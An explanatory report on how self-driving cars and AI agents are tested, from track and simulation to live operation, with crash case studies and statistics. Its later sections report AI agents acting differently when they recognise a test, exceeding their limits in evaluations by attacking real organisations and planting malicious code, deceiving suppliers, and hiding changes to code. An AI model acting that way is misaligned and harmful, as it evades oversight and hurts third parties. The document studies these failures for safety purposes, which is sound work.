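| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
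| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

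The car had enough room to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was a little under 50 metres away. Even with Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any computing delay.

NTSB names the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

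Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach drivers to watch for them and to test whether they did. But Uber had not designed its software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks.

Testing the software with the same dummies might still have missed the fault. The software could predict that someone would cross mid-block if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it might have done so with a plain dummy in daylight and passed. A better test would have used a figure pushing a bicycle at night. An engineer who knew that the software erased an object's history whenever it changed the label would have had good reason to look for objects that were hard to label.

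Uber later changed the software to keep that history and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is evidence that Uber fixed a known hazard, but it does not show how the car would handle one that nobody had anticipated.

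### San Francisco, 2023: what happened after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on the Michigan tests that it dragged her about 20 feet.

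A test town could have staged this with two cars and a soft dummy, but most track tests end at the first collision. In the Driving Intelligence Test at the simulated Mcity, a crash ends the lap. The robotic platforms on the real track help make a collision harmless but do not reproduce a person trapped under the car. Liu and colleagues' definition of behavioural safety includes preventing secondary incidents, which a test can't measure if it stops at the first impact.

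Each part of the sequence was foreseeable: a driver hits a pedestrian, a second car can't stop in time, and a car pulls over after a crash to clear the road. The combination was much harder to foresee. Peng's list for Mcity had 50 situations, which gives 2,450 ordered pairs of different situations and 117,600 ordered groups of three. At 12 minutes a run, typical of the track tests at GoMentum, running every pair once would take 490 hours, and running every group of three would take 2.7 years of continuous testing.

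Testers could shorten the list of scenarios by starting from the car's automatic responses. For a rule such as "pull over after a collision", they would ask when moving the car would make things worse. One of the first answers is when a person is under the car, however that person got there. This approach finds a dangerous response without listing every sequence of events that could trigger it, but only if testers know what the automatic responses are.

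### San Francisco, 2025: too many dark signals at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes robotaxis that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

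A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose a company can answer 40 requests a minute. At 10 or even 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any delay. At 45, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, and Waymo does not give the real ones, but they fit its statement that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. The procedure had seemed reliable on live streets because demand had never exceeded the limit.

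Mcity's staff can switch off a traffic signal. A single Waymo car tested there would probably have stopped, requested confirmation, received it promptly and driven on. The test would have been realistic for that junction but would not have revealed the problem, which depended on the size of the fleet and the power cut.

Waymo could have run a better test without using streets, by making hundreds of parked cars send requests at the same moment or by simulating the queue. Power cuts are a familiar hazard, so a planner who asked what would happen if many traffic signals failed together might well have found the weakness.

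Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out. Staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A test town with one or two cars can't reproduce that kind of gridlock.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests, but it may also remove some checks that would have caught a mistake. The company therefore needs evidence about the cars' decisions at these junctions as well as about the queue of requests.

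### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Tests should cover ordinary conditions as well as unusual events like the power cut and the Cruise crash. Liu and colleagues argue for checking basic competence too because, they say, over 90 per cent of crashes happen in ordinary conditions. They attribute that figure to *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024).

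Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles in California. Of the automated-vehicle crashes, 1,099 involved Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves within their operational design domain, and 1,001 involved Level 2 systems, which help a driver who must keep watching the road.

The article's text does not state the 90 per cent figure directly. About 5 per cent of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and 1.8 per cent involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93 per cent, which may be how Liu and colleagues reached their figure.

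The result depends on what counts as unusual. Another 11 per cent of the crashes happened in rain and 3.5 per cent at dawn or dusk. If those count too, and none of the groups overlap, the unusual share rises to 21 per cent, which still leaves most crashes in ordinary conditions.

Disrupted places accounted for 1.3 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, about a quarter of the automated vehicles' share. The Level 2 cars may explain this difference, so it may not show that automation in general copes badly with disruption. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the share for Level 2 cars was 7.48 per cent higher than for Level 4. If they mean percentage points, the Level 4 share was about 1.4 per cent, almost the same as for human drivers.

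The researchers matched each of 548 Level 4 crashes in California with five human-driven crashes at the same or a similar location, controlling for day of the week and time of day. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the Level 4 vehicles (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 10.8). The odds that the vehicle was turning were about twice as high.

The study compared only crashes, so it can show which conditions make up a larger share of one group's crashes, but not the crash risk per mile or how many trips ended safely in those conditions. Some of the crashes also do not reflect the software's driving. A human was driving the Level 4 vehicle in 72 per cent of the 67 cases where it ran into the back of an ordinary vehicle.

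The study supports testing in ordinary conditions, although it is weak evidence for a figure as exact as 90 per cent. Failures can be hard to predict even in ordinary conditions. The Tempe crash happened on a dry, lit road, and the roundabout fault in the simulated Mcity appeared in normal traffic.

### Estimating how many surprises remain

Nobody can list the situations that are still unknown, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how often they will occur. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out a simple rule for this, now called the Good-Turing estimate:

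chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

The share of future incidents that will be of a new kind is about n₁/N, where N is the number of incidents so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a company has recorded 2,000 incidents and 60 of them are each the only one of their kind, about 3 per cent of future incidents will be of a new kind. At 2,000 incidents a year, that is more than one a week.

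If one of the 2,000 incidents were removed at random, there would be a 3 per cent chance that the remaining 1,999 included nothing like it, because 60 of the 2,000 are unlike any other. The rule works because the next real incident has almost the same chance of being new.

The algebra gives the same result. Let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i. The chance that this kind has not appeared after N incidents is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the average chance that the next incident is of a new kind is:

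Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The average number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives nearly the same sum, with one fewer factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. For rare kinds, that factor is almost 1.

The estimate has a margin of error. If another 30 kinds had appeared exactly twice, a standard formula would put the 95 per cent range at roughly 2 to 4 per cent. Several other things can make it misleading:

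- **How people define a kind.** "Pedestrian away from a crosswalk" might have hundreds of entries, while "pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night" might have one. Finer categories produce more single cases and a higher estimate, so analysts should fix the categories before they count. A form with only a few boxes has the opposite effect, because staff may file a new kind of incident under an old heading.
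- **Incidents with a shared cause.** If a company logged every robotaxi that got stuck in the San Francisco power cut, one event would add many similar entries. N would rise without much change in n₁, and surprises would seem rarer. It makes more sense to count the power cut once.
- **Changes in the service.** The estimate applies to the same mix of roads, weather and software. A company that expands from Phoenix to a city with snow can't assume that the 3 per cent still holds.

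The rule also doesn't indicate how severe a new kind of incident would be. The incident could involve a confusing road sign or a person trapped under the car.

The Good-Turing estimate has limits, but it can work for incidents from live operation because road conditions determine how often each kind appears. It fails for a planned test because the tester chooses those frequencies. For example, every scenario in the Driver Licensing Test has at least 33 cases. If each scenario counts as a kind, none appears only once, so the estimate gives a zero chance that the next case will be a new kind. If a tester staged hundreds of different scenarios once each, the estimate would be 100 per cent. Both results depend on the tester's schedule, so neither measures how likely new conditions are on the road.

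Random simulated traffic falls between these cases. Liu and colleagues designed the Driving Intelligence Test to find what they call "unknown unsafe" events, such as the roundabout fault. If analysts weighted the results to correct for the events that the simulator made more common, they could estimate how many new kinds of crash further laps would reveal, but only in the simulator. The simulated traffic can combine its designers' chosen behaviours in countless ways, but it will not include a citywide power cut unless someone adds one.

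### When almost every surprise is different

Companies usually deal with surprises by fixing each one after it happens. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, argues that this may not be enough, because surprises may have a heavy tail, meaning there are a great many kinds, each extremely rare, that together are still common.

Two invented fleets show the difference. Each meets 100 surprises in its first million miles, and engineers permanently fix every kind they see.

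| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | 10 times per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 100 | 100 |
| After fixing those from the first million miles | Almost 0 | 99.9 |
| After fixing those from 100 million miles | Almost 0 | About 90 |

Both fleets have 100 surprises in the first million miles, so the total can't be used to tell which fleet has the bigger problem. The Good-Turing estimate can, because it takes the share of surprises whose kind has appeared only once as the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. In Fleet A, the same 10 kinds keep recurring and almost none appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. In Fleet B, nearly all 100 surprises are different, so the estimate is close to 100 per cent.

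Real traffic probably includes both common and rare problems. Engineers can fix the common ones quickly, which lowers the incident rate. If the remaining problems form a heavy tail, progress then slows, and a forecast based on the early improvement will be too optimistic.

This is compatible with the finding that most crashes happen in ordinary conditions. Suppose 90 of every 100 crashes have ordinary causes and 10 have rare ones. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the ordinary crashes, 9 remain, and the 10 crashes with rare causes now make up more than half of the total. A developer with a poor car should work on ordinary driving first, while one with a very good car has more reason to worry about rare causes.

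Fleet B is a pessimistic example because it assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, when some repairs fix many. Once Uber's software stored where an object had been, it was better prepared for anything hard to classify, including objects its engineers had not thought of.

A car can also have a general response to situations it does not understand, such as slowing down or stopping, but no single response is always safe. The Cruise car did harm by moving when it should have stayed still, and the Waymo cars obstructed traffic by failing to move.

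Test towns can help check these general responses. Outsiders could invent strange situations and keep them secret from the developers, as Peng proposed for the exact speeds and distances in his tests. A car that handled 50 of these situations sensibly would have shown some ability to deal with the unfamiliar. The result would still not give a failure rate for the street, because the situations would have been invented rather than sampled from real traffic.

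## Do AI agents behave in a sandbox as they do on live systems?

AI agents are also tested in artificial environments. An agent is a program built around a language model, a type of AI that produces text. The program gives the model a task and tools, such as email or web search. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. In a sandbox, the tools act on a simulated company or network instead of a real one.

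Agents often behave differently on live systems. Real people make requests that the simulation left out, and a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In 2026, some agents acted on real organisations' systems during developers' tests.

### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that all 32 steps would take a person 20 hours.

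Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder reports that later models nearly complete the whole range.

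Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement from April to May precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, their nine successes would still be split at least this unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a better sign of progress because the earlier version had never finished it.

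The range is easier to attack than many real networks. It is small and has no active defenders or defensive software. The agent starts with access to it and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Even weak defences could make a large difference over 32 steps. If security staff had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and removing the agent at each step, it would get through all 32 only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). A completion rate of 60 per cent would then fall to about 12 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and an agent that could lose its access might move more carefully, so measuring the real figure requires a defended range. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

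AISI has also used models on a staging copy of its own research platform, a duplicate where engineers try changes before making them live. Over two weeks, AISI staff and a range of models found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The platform had real defences, but staff worked with the models, so the exercise does not show what an agent would have achieved alone.

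### The same business in simulation and in an office

Running a small shop allows a closer comparison, because Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has tested them on this task both in simulation and in a real shop. It first built a simulated vending machine business, which *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings.

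The customers in this simulation are a formula:

daily sales = base sales × price effect × day and weather effects × variety effect

The program adds random variation and limits sales to the stock in the machine. Another language model chooses each product's base sales, a reference price and how strongly customers react to price. For example, if a price 10 per cent above the reference cuts sales by 20 per cent, the price effect is 0.8. Simulated customers can choose whether to buy, but they can't ask for a discount.

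Later in 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives the results. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and a tablet for payment, and staff could message the agent at any time.

| | Simulated business | Office shop, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
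| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff |
| Suppliers | Emails written by another AI model, based on real product information | Andon Labs, acting as the wholesaler |
| Restocking | A second AI agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Length and repetition | Five runs per model, of up to 2,000 messages each | One run of about a month |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,217.93 on average | Lost money |

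The best simulated result was well above the $844.05 scored by the one person who tried the simulation. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased the value of the business in only three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

The office shop lost money partly because of what customers asked for:

- **Metal cubes.** One employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, and others followed. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
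- **Discounts.** Staff talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to bargain down their own prices. It gave some products away, including a cube.
- **Unusual offers.** A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied only that it would bear the request in mind.
- **Attempts to cause trouble.** Staff asked for sensitive products and for instructions for making harmful substances. The agent refused.

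The agent offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who, as one of them pointed out, made up about 99 per cent of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2.50 and sells for $3, that discount lowers the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 25 cents on every sale. The agent announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, blamed the difference in performance mainly on customers being able to talk to the agent. This "created all of these strange scenarios", PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes him as saying. The article describes the simulated customers as AI bots, but the paper shows that only the suppliers replied in words in the simulation.

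His explanation is plausible, but the two tests differed in other ways, including the model. To measure the effect of conversation alone, Andon Labs would have to run the same model in two simulations, one with silent customers and one with customers who haggle.

The simulation predicted one kind of failure. In both the simulation and the office, an agent that usually handled simple tasks lost track of basic facts and made further mistakes based on the first one. In one simulated run, the agent tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. In the office, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist and later claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

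### What changed in the second phase

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks at a loss had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes.

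Anthropic added a second agent as a manager, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same model, so the manager had many of the first agent's weaknesses.

Some of the improvement in the second phase may have come from the customers rather than from a better agent. Staff grew tired of pressing for deals and later tried less often to trick the agent. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had not yet lost interest, also found ways to get products for free when Anthropic lent them the system.

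Staff still found new weaknesses. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent offered them a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A simulation would have revealed these problems only if its designers had thought to include onion contracts or shoplifters.

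Andon Labs has since added some real-world difficulties to the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version covers a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than the best models earn.

Other researchers have built simulated online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews them, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Such results can also hide how an agent made its money. In a competition between simulated vending machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, 2026), but it also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 agreements with competitors (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows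 Profit-Driven AI Risks*).

Even a full record of an agent's actions does not settle whether the agent recognised that it was in an experiment. Vending Times points out that this is unclear for the models in the experiment it discusses.

### When a model recognises the test

A simple controller treats a test like any other input. If a thermostat receives a reading of 10 degrees, it turns the heating on, whether the reading comes from a cold room or a tester's laptop. A controller can detect a test only if engineers program it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A language model can recognise a test without such programming, from clues such as an unlikely company name or a suspiciously easy chance to cheat. This is called evaluation awareness.

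Many models write out their reasoning before they act. One way to measure whether they recognise a test is for researchers, or another model, to count how often they write that the situation is a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of reasoning containing such statements rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one training run.

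Searching a model's output for remarks that it is being tested can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. Petersson (2026) demonstrated this approach in a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, using a copy of a real shop. The agent answered that it was running the real shop, but its processing may still have distinguished the copy from the original.

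A more demanding method, called steering, changes the model's internal activity. Researchers weaken the patterns linked to recognising a test, then run the test again. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on that recognition. Petersson says Anthropic has found that its models behave differently when they recognise a simulation. His slides, published by AI Engineer (2026), include a chart comparing awareness with misconduct in four Claude models from 2026. The chart labels one of them "unsteered", so the comparison probably includes steered versions too.

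Evaluation awareness can make a good test result much less informative. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misconduct when it does and does not. The tester observes:

misconduct rate in the test = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

Suppose the agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of other runs. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the tester sees misconduct in 8 per cent of runs, which is close to the 10 per cent that could occur on live systems, where there is no test to recognise. If it recognises nine-tenths of the tests, the tester sees misconduct in only 1 per cent of runs, and the rate on live systems could be ten times as high.

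The same problem affects a test with no misconduct. A hundred clean runs would normally rule out a misconduct rate above about 3 per cent. But if the agent recognised the test in 90 of them and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other ten provide evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, and that evidence is as weak as the Tesla's ten passes at Mcity.

Testers can't solve this just by discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test. In some of the remaining runs, the model may have recognized the test without writing that down. The situations with the strongest incentives to misbehave may also look most like tests, in which case the remaining runs would mostly cover situations with weaker incentives.

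Recognising a simulation can also make an agent behave worse. In one simulated run that Petersson describes, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a faulty product because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. It might have treated a real customer better. A tester who sees misconduct in a simulation therefore can't assume that the agent would do the same in a real shop, but it would be risky to assume that it wouldn't.

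### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems but had deliberately given them internet access, partly so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. AISI had also switched off filters that the models' developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

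AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but says vigilant people stopped some of them from succeeding, sometimes narrowly.

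The figures don't give a reliable rate for either model. Most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things it had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, so the usual statistical formulas don't apply. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task look impossible without breaking its limits. But agents broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions too, so these mistakes don't explain every case.

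AISI does not know how far the agents treated the situation as fictional, and its findings so far are mixed. If an agent acted against real people because it thought they were part of a test, evaluation awareness would have increased the danger.

AISI has changed how it runs such tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is building controls that limit which outside systems an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. In July, a general security system raised the alarm only after data had begun leaving the test. AISI is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution.

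Anthropic and OpenAI had similar problems that summer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. A live system has no such score, so the test itself may have given the agents their reason to attack.

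These incidents make it harder to choose between realism and isolation. A sandbox with no internet access protects the public better, but it may prevent an agent from using tools it would normally have. Sufficiently accurate copies of the outside services the agent needs would avoid some of this problem.

### Evaluations in the open world

Some developers accept less control to make their tests more realistic. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on a live system among people who have their own reasons for dealing with it. The run may last months, and researchers study the records afterwards instead of relying on a single score. The office shop was an early example, although its customers worked for the company that made the model.

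Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines at AI companies and related firms, with sales of more than $14,000. By 2026, Andon Labs also had agents running a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the shop's owners gave the agent $100,000 and told it to make a profit. The agent hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

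The agents have managers' powers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself formally employs the two full-time workers at the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. This limits the harm a bad decision could do to the workers, but the evaluation therefore does not test whether an agent could safely take over an employer's legal duties.

The café revealed problems that a sales formula would probably not show. Petersson says Google's Gemini model, which ran the café first, agreed to a 99 per cent discount. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate but also turned down an influencer's offer to promote the café in exchange for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth accepting.

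GPT-5.5 also made a mistake about the opening hours, concluding that they were the best possible because the café made no sales outside them. The café had never opened at other times, so its records could not show how many people would have come.

The café's finances can't show which model was better, because Gemini was in charge when newspaper articles about the opening brought in unusual numbers of customers, and GPT-5.5 took over later, under different conditions. A fair comparison would need many similar cafés, each randomly assigned a model. One café with one change of manager provides useful examples of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often those problems occur.

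Irregular tests the security skills of AI models. Its *FrontierCyber* argues that finding faults in live software is not a benchmark, because the results depend on the choice of system, timing, equipment and luck. Once a researcher discloses a fault, it cannot serve as a fresh test of another model. Irregular therefore tests models on real software in a controlled environment. Every model faces the same system, but the test leaves out the people who would be using and defending it.

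Sandbox tests are much cheaper to repeat than live tests. The Decoder reports that a full-length attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Opening a second café to repeat a live test would cost far more, and its customers would be different.

In case studies from 2026, Anthropic researchers searched many simulated workplaces for failures and found agents altering records and hiding changes to code. Developers can now build tests for these failures. The case studies do not show how often the failures occur, because the researchers deliberately looked for situations where an agent might cause harm.

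To run repeated trials that start from a real history, Andon Labs copies a live business at a chosen moment, including the agent's records of past work, and continues the copy as a simulation. Petersson says that agents seem much less likely to recognise that they are in a simulation, especially in their first few replies.

The company used this method after a listener asked one of its radio stations to play a song associated with Nazi marches and the agent, which was using Gemini, played it. The live incident happened once. Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models:

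| Model | Share of trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90 per cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

In some trials, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but Gemini played the song anyway. A tester who judged only the reasoning would have recorded the wrong result.

The trials show large differences between the models on this request. They are less useful for ruling out rare failures, since 25 refusals out of 25 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent. All the trials also start from the same station's history and the same request.

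Copying a business works best for decisions the agent makes soon after the simulation begins, like this one. To predict a café's profits over the next year, Andon Labs would still have to simulate a year of customers.

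## How is open-world testing combined with closed testing?

Andon Labs reproduced a mistake from a live radio station in a copy of the station. Developers of self-driving cars combine live and closed testing in much the same way. They move from the track onto public roads in stages, record failures, and reproduce them in simulation or on a closed course before going further.

Most of the evidence from large-scale operation in the United States comes from Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Crash records are enough to establish this difference, but they rarely show why a particular crash happened.

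### From the track to a full service

In supervised driving, the software controls the car on public roads while a trained driver watches and takes over when necessary. The main new evidence is the list of takeovers. Engineers can't observe what would have happened without a takeover, so they simulate the rest of the encounter. The company should stop testing if the software causes a crash, if a simulated encounter ends in a serious injury, or if drivers stop paying attention, as one did in Tempe.

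A good safety record with a supervising driver is weak evidence that the car is safe without one. Suppose that every 10,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and the driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car will crash once per million miles, compared with about three times for the average human driver. Without the supervising driver, it would crash 100 times per million miles.

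Developers can also run new software without letting it control the car, a method often called shadow mode. A person or an older version of the software drives, while the new version receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. A carmaker could count how often a new emergency braking system would have braked unnecessarily, without causing any rear-end collisions. If the system raised too many false alarms or missed obstacles that the human braked for, engineers would revise it. Like any recording, shadow mode can't show how other people would have reacted to the software's choices.

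The company then removes the driver in a small area with few cars. This tests the whole service for the first time, including how it handles passengers who leave a door open and how remote staff respond to the car's requests for help. The mileage is usually too low to show much about injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day each would need 13 months without an injury crash to show that they are no worse than human drivers, and almost 20 years without a serious-injury crash to show the same for serious injuries.

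A company therefore can't wait for statistics before it stops. One failure may be enough, because every car runs the same software and could repeat it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the 2023 crash in which one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

Companies expand by adding cars, hours, neighbourhoods and cities. The extra miles let them measure rarer crashes, and the expansion exposes problems that depend on fleet size, such as Waymo's backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut. If the crash rate rises, a company can shrink the area, stop driving in certain weather or put the safety drivers back.

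When a driverless fleet starts operating in a new city, there is little evidence of how safe it is there. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have been expected to have 1.2. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 30 per cent chance of having none. The evidence from Los Angeles is much stronger, because Waymo had no such crashes there when human drivers would have been expected to have about ten.

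In this gradual approach, sometimes called confidence bootstrapping, each stage supplies evidence for the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites work by Bishop and colleagues, who consider the approach inevitable and propose a statistical method to limit the risk. The pace matters because, under the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles after a million miles without an injury crash. At that rate, driving another million miles would cause about 3 injury crashes on average, while jumping to 20 million could cause 60.

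### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police records for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployment.

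The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these collisions involving injuries (confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent fewer involving airbag deployments (76 to 98). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

Waymo has since used the same methods for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

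| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Peer reviewers have checked the method behind Waymo's figures and the results for 56.7 million miles, but not the newer figures for more than 220 million miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) incorrectly calls the newer figures peer-reviewed.

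The last row of the table rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. That row also combines deaths with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a comparison of deaths alone would need at least 275 million miles of driving, and more if anyone died. Waymo has not quite driven that far.

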